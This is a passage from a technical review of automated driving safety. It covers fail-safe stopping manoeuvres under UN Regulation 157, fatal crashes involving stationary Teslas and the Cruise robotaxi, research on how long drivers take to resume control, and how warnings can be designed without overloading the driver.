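Zheng and colleagues define a fail-safe planner's task mathematically. The car's state includes its position, speed and direction, and the safe set contains every state that meets the safety requirements, such as not touching another vehicle. A valid plan must bring the car to an acceptable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, within a finite number of steps and keep it in such a condition from then on. The car must stay within the safe set at every step up to and including the one where it reaches that condition.

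This condition rules out driving on cautiously forever, which might keep the car in the safe set but never brings it to a stop. It also rules out swerving across a busy lane to stop on the shoulder if that takes the car out of the safe set. Because the condition includes the words "from K onwards", a car that stops successfully and is then hit from behind has not met it.

Different faults limit the car's options in different ways. A burst tyre changes how the car responds to steering, so it can no longer follow some paths. Glare doesn't affect how the car moves, but it reduces the area that the software can confirm is empty.

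One way to meet the condition is for the software to plan, several times a second, both the next short stretch of driving and a complete stop that could follow it. The car drives the new stretch only if the software can verify both parts. Otherwise, the car carries out the last verified stop. Zheng and colleagues credit Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff with a version that finds these stops quickly enough to use while driving.

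This only works if the car detects the problem early enough. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. If glare hides a stationary car until it is 50 metres away and there is no room to steer around it, the approaching car cannot avoid a collision.

Zheng and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on nearby traffic behaving as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If the driver behind is following too closely, the stop may cause a crash. Most of the methods also assume that faults are detected perfectly and that the brakes respond as commanded. Few connect the mathematical stopped state with what regulators mean by a minimal risk condition, so software could verify a stop that ends in the middle lane of a motorway.

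### From takeover request to standstill

UN Regulation 157 specifies when the system must ask the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, it must issue the request early enough that the car could still stop before the event if the driver did nothing. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event. It must also issue the request immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation.

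The system then keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally it must not stop the car during this phase. It has to escalate the request within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

The exception for severe failures would probably not apply to glare. UNECE counts only very unlikely failures as severe, such as the loss of an essential control unit. A single sensor failure counts only if something else also affects safe operation. A Level 3 car with a blinded camera must therefore be able to drive for at least ten more seconds on its other sensors.

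The table applies the sequence to the glare case. The car travels at 30 metres per second until the manoeuvre begins, then brakes at a constant 4 metres per second squared.

| Time after detection | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Takeover request | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest time to escalate the request | 120 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the manoeuvre, with hazard lights | 300 m |
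| 13 s | Usual earliest start of a lane change | 372 m |
| 17.5 s | Standstill | 412.5 m |

Braking from 30 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared alone takes 7.5 seconds (30 ÷ 4) and 112.5 metres (30² ÷ 8). The system should not aim to brake harder than this during the manoeuvre, except very briefly to alert the driver or in a severe failure. But the stopping distance is longer than the 106-metre detection range that corresponds to this speed, so the system has to brake harder to avoid a stationary car that appears at the edge of that range. For this, the regulation provides a separate emergency manoeuvre, which may use the full power of the brakes.

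Slowing down during the wait helps a lot. If the car slows by 1 metre per second every second, after ten seconds it has covered 250 metres and is travelling at 20 metres per second. It needs only another 50 metres to stop. It also travels more slowly through the part of the road where its sensing is worst. Because the road is bending, the glare may end before the ten seconds are over, and a driver who takes over after the glare ends has a much easier job.

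UNECE requires the car to stop where it achieves "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". That may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. Even a system that can change lanes may not find a free shoulder.

Reaching the shoulder also takes time. Under the regulation, sideways acceleration in a lane change should be at most 1 metre per second squared, on top of what is needed to follow a bend. At that rate, moving 3.5 metres to the side takes at least 3.7 seconds. In the table's example, the car is only 4.5 seconds from standstill when a lane change is normally first allowed. It would do better to brake more gently, which keeps it in traffic a little longer but gives it more time to reach the shoulder. At 2 metres per second squared, the stop takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. The rules allow an earlier lane change if, for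 example, the shoulder is about to end.

Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off and leaves the hazard lights on, and the car must not move again without manual input. (A later section covers remote operators, who may help a driverless car leave its stopped state.) Under the 2023 text, the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. UNECE has since adopted a supplement that revises the wording on restarts and restricts normal lane changes to roads where the system can cope with the speed of approaching vehicles.

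### Two stationary cars on US freeways

At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but hit it from behind, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (2025). The lorry overturned, and the Tesla ran off the road into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. FOX 35's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025), using information from the Florida Highway Patrol, reported that it was unclear why the car had stopped.

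Another Model 3 was stationary on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October. The weather was clear. A pickup truck hit the car from behind, killing the Tesla driver (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*).

The news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the US regulator. It matched the Florida crash by city, vehicle, month and time, according to its article *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. In both reports, Tesla lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car as stopped at 0 mph. The regulator's public file omits much of each report. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, notes that in both cases Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was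 within the system's operating area.

The matches look sound, but they don't establish why the cars stopped. The federal order covers crashes in which a Level 2 system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the system may not have caused the stop. Electrek suggests that in the Florida crash, the system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car. The system might also have stopped the car because the driver ignored its warnings, a Level 2 response that a later section covers. These explanations would call for different remedies. In the first case, the car shouldn't have stopped at all, while in the last, the fallback worked as designed but left the car in a dangerous place.

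The danger of a stopped car's position doesn't depend on why the car stopped. A driver who approaches it at 30 metres per second, takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop. If the driver realises only at 130 metres that the car ahead isn't moving, the impact speed is about 51 km/h (√(30² − 2 × 5 × 70) = 14.1 metres per second). At night, drivers may see tail lights from much farther away, but they take longer to judge that the lights are stationary. Hazard lights help with this, but every approaching driver still has to notice them in time.

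Brettin and colleagues argue that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe. The conclusion depends on their assumptions about traffic, but it does show that braking to a stop isn't always an adequate fallback.

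### The Cruise crash

A car can also do harm by trying to reach a better stopping place. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

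Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it responded to by pulling the car out of traffic. Pulling over is usually preferred, and it might have been appropriate after a minor scrape, but this car had already stopped and should have stayed where it was.

In terms of the planning condition, the software had the wrong safe set. It checked for a clear path to the kerb, but its model didn't include a person under the car, so any proof that the manoeuvre was safe would not have applied to the real situation. Redundant brakes and steering would not have prevented this either, because they would have carried out the same mistaken command.

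Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November so that they would stay put after similar collisions. This change is sensible because a collision is good reason to doubt a car's sensing. A stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit by other traffic, but those dangers take time to develop, and someone may be able to check around the car before it moves. Regulation 157 takes a similar approach on motorways. After a collision, the system must respond as national traffic rules require, for instance by stopping, and must issue a takeover request, though a driverless robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to receive it.

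### Sharing the risk

The choice of manoeuvre also affects who is in danger. Suppose a car is following 30 metres behind the one in the glare case, at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stopping in 120 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the follower has 142.5 metres to stop (the gap plus the front car's stopping distance) and avoids a collision. If the car ahead brakes at 8, the follower has only 86 metres and hits it. Hard braking protects the occupants from an obstacle in front but puts the people behind at greater risk. When there is no obstacle, gentler braking is usually better for everyone.

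A lane change towards the shoulder affects other drivers more directly. For a normal lane change, UNECE doesn't allow the system to make an approaching driver brake harder than 3.0 metres per second squared. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system should aim to keep that braking to no more than 3.7. If the car is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane, the gap that must remain in front of the approaching vehicle also falls, from the distance the automated car covers in one second to what it covers in half a second.

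Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a vehicle in the next lane is approaching at 30, and its driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins. The normal rule requires a gap of about 41 metres (10 × 0.4 + 10² ÷ 6 + 20), while the fallback rule requires about 28 (10 × 0.4 + 10² ÷ 7.4 + 10). The approaching driver has 13 metres less margin so that the automated car can leave the traffic sooner.

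This seems a reasonable trade-off, because braking at 3.7 m/s² is firm but manageable, and a car stopped in a live lane would endanger the same driver and many others. The regulation requires the system to minimise the risks to both occupants and other road users, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other in general. It is stricter about swerving out of the lane to avoid a crash. The car may do so only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for everyone else.

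One view is that the safety of other road users should get extra weight, because the occupants chose the automated car and benefit from it, while the people around it did not choose it. But a robotaxi passenger has no more control over a failed sensor than the driver behind, who already has a duty to keep a safe distance. Minimising total expected harm treats everyone equally, but it could justify exposing one motorcyclist to a grave risk to spare several passengers a small one. A better rule would be that other road users should only have to cope with what they already face in ordinary traffic, such as moderate braking with a clear signal. UNECE's figures are broadly consistent with such a limit.

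Manufacturers can also avoid some of these trade-offs by restricting where the system operates. Brettin and colleagues propose limiting a vehicle's operational design domain to situations where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. On a motorway, this could rule out automated driving in a long tunnel or through roadworks without a shoulder, or require a much lower speed. A Level 3 car would then issue more takeover requests, but could do so well before the difficult stretch, while it could still stop safely.

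## How long does a driver need to take back control?

In experiments, drivers typically brake or steer two to three seconds after a takeover request. Some take about ten times as long, and even fast drivers don't have full control of the car when they first brake or steer. When a Level 2 system fails without alerting them, some drivers don't act at all.

### From the signal to steady driving

Suppose a Level 3 driver is reading a message on a phone when the car issues a takeover request. The driver has to:

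1. notice the signal and recognise what it means
2. look up at the road
3. understand the scene, including the car's speed and lane and the position of nearby vehicles
4. decide whether to brake, steer or carry on
5. put the phone down and move hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals
6. steer and brake until the car is stable and clear of danger

The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the road. Researchers usually measure takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time from the request, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) counts only a deliberate input as an intervention, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed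 beyond 10%. By either definition, takeover time ends when the sixth step begins.

Drivers touch the wheel quickly because moving their hands is almost a reflex. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which the time drivers needed to get into position hardly varied between situations. Understanding a busy scene takes longer, so a driver can be holding the wheel without knowing whether the next lane is free. In a 2014 simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers more than a kilometre.

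Braking also takes time to have an effect. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on public roads. They measured time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. In 2,031 cases the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of these the lowest time to collision came after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts lasted more than five seconds.

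Pressing the brake may not immediately increase the time to collision, which is the gap s divided by the closing speed c. The time to collision rises only when the car is decelerating, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than c²/s. With a 60-metre gap closing at 15 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds and the threshold is 3.75 metres per second squared (15² ÷ 60). If the driver brakes tentatively and slows the car at 2 metres per second squared, the time to collision keeps falling at first.

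### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all used driving simulators, and five used real cars. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

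Comparisons within a single experiment are the most informative because other conditions stay the same. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a hands-free visual task, such as watching a mounted screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They also responded 1.41 seconds faster to a request with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, although few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

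When drivers had more time before the system reached its limit, they took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take back control. They could presumably have acted sooner but had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation. A short takeover time in an emergency does not reliably predict how quickly the same person would respond to a routine request.

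Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied requests to take back control during ordinary motorway driving, with no emergency. Their 26 participants drove a simulator at 70 mph and either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and the requests came at random times. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Those reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The sample is small, and the slowest time may reflect a driver who was relaxed rather than incapable of responding faster, but manufacturers have to plan for both.

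The table converts these results into distances at 30 metres per second.

| Measurement | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest driver, no urgency (Eriksson and Stanton) | 1.9 s | 57 m |
| Average in highly urgent situations (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.25 s | 68 m |
| Average over all conditions (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Average with a device in the hand (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.61 s | 108 m |
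| Average in situations of low urgency (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.95 s | 119 m |
| Slowest driver, no urgency (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 s | 771 m |

Braking adds to these distances. A driver who responds in the overall average time travels 82 metres before braking and another 90 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, for a total of 172 metres. In the glare case, the system's detection range at this speed is 106 metres even in clear conditions. A takeover request would therefore come too late for a stationary car that appears at the edge of that range, so the system has to brake by itself.

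A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), found longer takeover times for urgent requests and shorter ones in heavy traffic. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The two teams analysed different sets of studies and may have classified urgency and traffic differently. Until someone resolves the conflict, engineers shouldn't predict a driver's takeover time by adding up published effects.

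Sekadakis and Yannis also found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. A sudden hazard could produce both fast reactions and crashes, so this doesn't establish that one causes the other. Still, a short takeover time alone doesn't show that a handover was safe.

### When no request comes

Level 2 drivers should take over faster because they are already supposed to be watching the road. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at higher levels. When the same experiment tested conditions with and without a takeover request, the request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across all the studies, however, the average was slightly lower without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), probably because the studies without a request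 mostly involved Level 2 drivers who were already watching.

These averages cannot include drivers who never responded. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) analysed a test-track experiment in which 76 people each supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary object, which the system did nothing to avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit it, some without putting their hands on the wheel. All 21 had reported high trust in the system. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to their response.

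In a related test-track experiment, the car issued a takeover request before the same kind of event, and nobody crashed. Drivers knew from the request that the car would no longer deal with what was ahead. In the experiment without a request, drivers could see the object but may have expected the car to avoid it. A Level 2 driver can therefore respond too late even while looking at the road.

Keeping hands on the wheel matters more if the steering stops following the road. Suppose the car in the glare case is 1.8 metres wide and centred in a 3.5-metre lane, on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, when its wheels straighten without warning. It has 0.85 metres of space on each side, so it reaches the lane marking after about 41 metres (√(2 × 1,000 × 0.85)), or 1.4 seconds. The average Level 2 takeover time is about 50% longer than that. A driver with their hands on the wheel has a better chance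 of reacting in time because they can feel it move.

This is one reason to be cautious about hands-free Level 2 systems. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze argues on behalf of the European Transport Safety Council that regulators should prohibit them until scientists agree that they are safe. The test-track experiment doesn't refute this, because it tested whether drivers recognised an obstacle, not how quickly they could correct a steering failure.

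Wang and Zhou's recordings contain possible examples of silent failure in real traffic. They reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers in cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those 323, that vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. The recordings don't show which component was at fault. Because the sample contains only takeovers, it can't be used to measure how often drivers miss a failure. Openpilot users may also be unusually knowledgeable.

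In July 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented work on vehicle controllability and driver reactions to the UN group revising Regulation 171, according to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs. Its researchers had also tested automatic lane changes by Level 2 cars on a motorway near Nashville. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system changed lanes in about five seconds. If something goes wrong at the start, a driver who takes 2.14 seconds to respond will act after more than 40% of the lane-change time has passed.

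Another system in the Nashville tests moved into very small gaps and forced vehicles behind it to brake hard. Mattas and colleagues saw this as a sign of possible over-reliance, because the supervising driver should ideally have rejected such manoeuvres. The drivers were safety drivers in an experiment, so ordinary owners are unlikely to supervise more closely.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people whatever work can't be automated. That work includes taking over when the system fails, which is harder than the original job because something has already gone wrong.

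Automation also leaves operators less prepared to take over. Their manual skills fade without practice, and if they haven't been controlling the process, they have to work out its current state before acting. Continuous monitoring doesn't solve this, because even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

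Koopman applies the argument to a hypothetical car that stops at stop signs. The driver stays ready to brake if the car misses half of them, but hardly any driver will be ready when it runs one after stopping correctly at 999 in a row.

A more reliable system can lead to more crashes or fewer, depending on how much rarer its errors become and how many more of them the driver misses. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours and the driver misses 1% of these errors, causing a crash every 10,000 hours. If an improved system makes an error once in 1,000 hours but its complacent driver misses 30% of them, crashes become three times as frequent. If the improved system makes an error only once in 10,000 hours, crashes fall to 70% below the original rate, even with the same complacent driver. Bainbridge's argument is most worrying for systems that are reliable enough to make drivers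 complacent but still require them to intervene fairly often.

Research on driving supports her point about vigilance. *Evidence review exploring human factors*, from Britain's National Centre for Social Research, found that drivers using Level 2 systems were less attentive and less aware of the situation than those driving manually. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites evidence that drivers using assistance were more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. The test-track crashes are harder to dismiss, because they involved a real car and followed only half an hour of reliable assistance.

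Some evidence also suggests that drivers don't stop supervising entirely. In Wang and Zhou's sample, 65.6% of the drivers who braked or steered began before the system disengaged. This is only modest evidence of foresight, because they typically began less than a tenth of a second earlier and braking itself switches many systems off.

The argument that drivers lose skill through automation is weaker. Most owners still drive manually on some roads, whereas a plant operator may not control a process by hand for months. Short experiments measure the effects of interruption well but can't detect skills that fade over years. In Eriksson and Stanton's study, takeover requests came 30 to 45 seconds apart, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment with only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving before each request. Drivers in such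 experiments may also be more alert than they would be after an uneventful hour. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers improved the second time, which suggests that practice helps, although participants may also have been expecting another request.

### Why averages mislead

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Suppose they follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with a median of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then 4.8 seconds, but 5% of drivers need more than 10.7 seconds and 1% need more than 16. If a fleet issues 100,000 takeover requests a day, about 6,300 responses would take longer than 10 seconds.

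Published averages don't show this tail. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers in the 129 studies could have been much slower than the averages, and that crashes are outliers in the distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread of takeover times increases with the average. A situation that slows the typical driver by a second may therefore slow the slowest drivers by several. Stanton told The Engineer, in *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, that designers should accommodate "the full range of response times".

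In practice, this means designing for the slowest plausible driver, such as someone watching a film with a laptop on their knees. No lead time is long enough for a driver who has fainted, so a Level 3 car's minimal risk manoeuvre has to cover everyone who doesn't respond in time. On this view, UN Regulation 157's ten-second minimum is reasonable if the car can stop safely afterwards. When a Level 2 system fails silently, the driver doesn't get those ten seconds, and the failure itself doesn't trigger an automatic stop.

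Some drivers who respond late will take over while the car is already stopping. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) found in four studies that drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the car's, and that this was the main reason they intervened. Such a driver may steer towards the shoulder without checking the next lane. SAE's definitions allow a Level 4 system to block the driver from taking over if this reduces crash risk, but a Level 3 system depends on the driver being able to take over.

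### Buying more time

The obvious remedy is to lengthen the lead time, which is the interval between the takeover request and the point where the system reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and describe the lead time as takeover time plus a buffer for the driver to understand the situation and steady the car. Across the studies they compared, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer in the recommended lead time averaged 6 seconds. The total is 8.65 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 260 metres. Experiments commonly use a lead time of seven seconds, which looks short by comparison.

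Drivers who get more warning use little of the extra time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, increasing the lead time from 3 to 15 seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.07 to 3.08 seconds, so the time left after takeover grew from about one second to about twelve.

It is difficult for a system to detect a problem early enough to give the driver 15 seconds' warning. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 450 metres in that time. A map can show the end of a motorway from that distance, but a camera may not detect glare until the car reaches it. Early requests also interrupt drivers for problems that may disappear, and Liang and colleagues report that drivers can mistake these requests for false alarms. They conclude that handovers get worse again when the lead time is unnecessarily long, but don't give a general figure for how long is too long. In one study, older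 people preferred 45 seconds' warning to 15.

Liang and colleagues favour lead times that adapt to the driver. Using the sensors described in a later section, a car could warn someone holding a phone earlier than someone watching the road. This avoids needlessly early requests, but if the car mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, it will warn that driver too late. When a hazard is already close, the car can only gain time by slowing down. A hazard 210 metres ahead is 7 seconds away at 30 metres per second and 10.5 seconds away at 20 metres per second.

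A staged request first asks the driver to look up and get ready, then asks for control some seconds later. There is limited evidence that this would help. In the few experiments that tested it, drivers who could anticipate a request responded 0.54 seconds faster, according to Zhang and colleagues. The larger benefit is probably that the driver has looked at the traffic before having to act. But if the first stage often comes to nothing, drivers may learn to ignore it, and a Level 3 driver who has to keep looking up loses much of the benefit of the system. (The next section covers the form of these signals.)

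In a gradual handover, the driver and the system steer together for a while. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the system is doing and push against it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared this with traded control, where either the driver or the system steers. During simulated silent failures, drivers with shared control reacted faster, used less steering force and kept a longer minimum time to collision. But drivers who felt they had sufficient control tended to react more slowly, so their confidence was a poor measure of readiness.

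Shared control also has drawbacks. The system may resist a correct action by the driver, especially if it has failed to detect an obstacle and is steering towards it. Drivers in the experiment were less likely to feel that the car understood them when there was more conflict over the steering. The method also works only while the driver is holding the wheel, which suits Level 2 but would take away much of the freedom that Level 3 offers.

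## How can a car warn and inform the driver without overloading them?

A takeover request arrives when the driver has the least attention to spare, because they have to interpret both the signal and the road. A badly designed message can take up time the driver needs to respond.

Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. It depends on the person as well as the task. Joining a motorway may take up all of a learner's capacity but very little of a lorry driver's. The driver needs the remainder, called spare capacity, to deal with anything unexpected.

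### Measuring workload

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. They then choose the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they choose it.

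Suppose a driver rates a takeover 80 for mental demand (weight 4), 90 for time pressure (weight 5), 60 for effort (weight 3), 50 for frustration (weight 1), 40 for poor performance (weight 2) and 20 for physical demand (weight 0). The weighted score is 72 (1,080 ÷ 15). Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, which here is 57.

Drivers can only answer a workload questionnaire after the event. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), participants answered the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire aloud after each takeover, while the simulated car drove itself to the next scenario. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) adapts the questionnaire to automated cars. In its pilot study, 25 students drove through six manual and automated stages in 15 minutes and answered the questions at the end. One warning came five seconds before a takeover and another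 came a minute before, but a single score for the whole drive can't show how demanding each one was.

A second task measures workload during the drive. In a common version, the driver presses a button in response to a light or small vibration every few seconds. Slow or missed responses suggest that driving is using most of the driver's capacity. Researchers also use second tasks to create workload. *When Context Dominates* (2026) used a 2-back task, in which participants listen to a series of items and respond when one matches the item two places earlier. In the experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, participants had to drop a similar task as soon as they received a takeover request. Real drivers should do the same, but a task dropped at that point can't measure workload during the busiest seconds.

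Eye tracking fills some of this gap. Pupils widen with mental effort, and drivers who are thinking hard tend to look straight ahead and check their mirrors less. But pupils react more strongly to light than to effort, so pupil size is a nearly useless measure of effort in low sun. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) recorded pupil size 200 times a second but analysed it only for people who were watching the road, because those using a phone were looking at something different.

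Heart rate, sweating and brain activity also change with workload. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, recorded drivers' brain waves in a simulator. Drivers who reported being more aware of the situation had weaker alpha waves towards the back of the head, which is usually a sign of visual attention. But the statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation, far too little for a car to judge how busy a particular driver is.

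### From too little demand to too much

Too little demand is also a problem. In 2002 Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that a person's mental capacity shrinks when a task asks little of them. For example, a driver whose capacity has shrunk to 80% of normal couldn't handle an emergency that requires 90%, though an alert driver could.

Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes an attempt to produce it on a test track. Participants watched videos during 30 minutes of eventful automated driving. The safety driver then turned the videos off, and the car drove repetitive laps until a final takeover request. Giving fatigued drivers something more to do can help. In a 2014 experiment by Paul Atchley and colleagues, drivers who were given a verbal task near the end of an 80- to 90-minute drive kept their lane better.

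A failure can move a driver from underload to overload within seconds. In their literature review *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large warn that automation can make workload change erratically, and that a sudden handover may startle drivers or leave them unsure which mode the car is in. In the glare case, a driver who had almost nothing to do must suddenly deal with an alarm, a bend, the traffic and the sun. The 20 drivers interviewed for *Driver Assistant* (2025) said emergency takeover requests put them under considerable pressure.

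*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) examines spare capacity separately from situation awareness, which means perceiving what is on the road, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. This distinction helps in designing messages, because a good message adds a lot of awareness while using little capacity, and a long explanation may do the reverse.

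### Sight, sound and touch

A visual message doesn't work until the driver looks at it, and reading it takes their eyes off the road. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites a field study of 100 cars, which found that glances away from the road of 1.7 seconds or longer significantly increased crash risk. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels 51 metres in 1.7 seconds. Displays are better suited to information that can wait, such as which mode is active.

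Sound reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, and vibration also works in a noisy car. In the pooled experiments in the previous section, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster when a request included sound or vibration, a difference of 42 metres at this speed. That evidence suggests that removing the chime from a degraded-camera alert, as NHTSA says Tesla did, slows drivers' responses, even if the chime had been annoying.

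Combining senses helps further, but the benefit is limited. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues gave 24 people takeover requests by sound, a vibrating seat or both. With both, drivers got their hands to the wheel faster than with vibration alone, but they didn't brake or change lanes significantly sooner.

### Matching intensity to urgency

In 2013, Ioannis Politis, Stephen Brewster and Frank Pollick tested warnings using every combination of light, sound and vibration at three levels of urgency. Drivers recognised the most urgent warnings fastest and most accurately, and responded faster when a warning used more senses. They also found such warnings more annoying, although annoyance rose less than perceived urgency.

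There is good reason to save a car's strongest signals for real emergencies. If the car alerts three of the driver's senses to a new speed limit, it has no stronger signal left to warn of a blinded camera. *From semi to fully autonomous vehicles* (Bellet, Cunneen and colleagues, 2019) describes a progression that most existing assistance systems follow. The car informs the driver when danger is distant, warns as danger and time pressure increase, and intervenes when the driver probably can't act in time.

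### One message at a time

People respond more slowly to a second signal when it closely follows the first, even if one is a sound and the other a light. Jonathan Levy, Harold Pashler and Erwin Boer showed this in a driving simulator in 2006. Participants had to answer a simple question about a sound or an image and also brake when the car ahead did. The closer together the two signals came, the longer participants took to brake, because even a highly practised response like braking had to wait for the other decision.

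A car that announces a motorway exit and a camera failure at the same time may delay the driver's response to the failure. The car has to rank messages by urgency, but it also has to interrupt a less urgent message that has already started and hold back anything that can wait until the driver is in steady control.

### What to do, or what broke

A driver can follow the instruction "Take over" without knowing anything about cameras, whereas "Forward camera degraded" describes a fault and leaves the driver to work out the consequences. But wrong instructions can do more harm than wrong information, as Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder found in a 2001 experiment on aircraft icing. They gave pilots either information about where ice was forming or commands for dealing with it. Both helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid.

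A car with a failed sensor can safely ask the driver to take over, because that request is right whatever the sensor has missed. A detailed command such as "steer left" is riskier, because the car must first detect that the left lane is free. Drivers may not notice such directions anyway. Petermeijer and colleagues played some signals from only the left or the right, but almost everyone overtook on the left regardless, and most participants hadn't realised that the signals had a direction.

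### Showing what the system can and can't see

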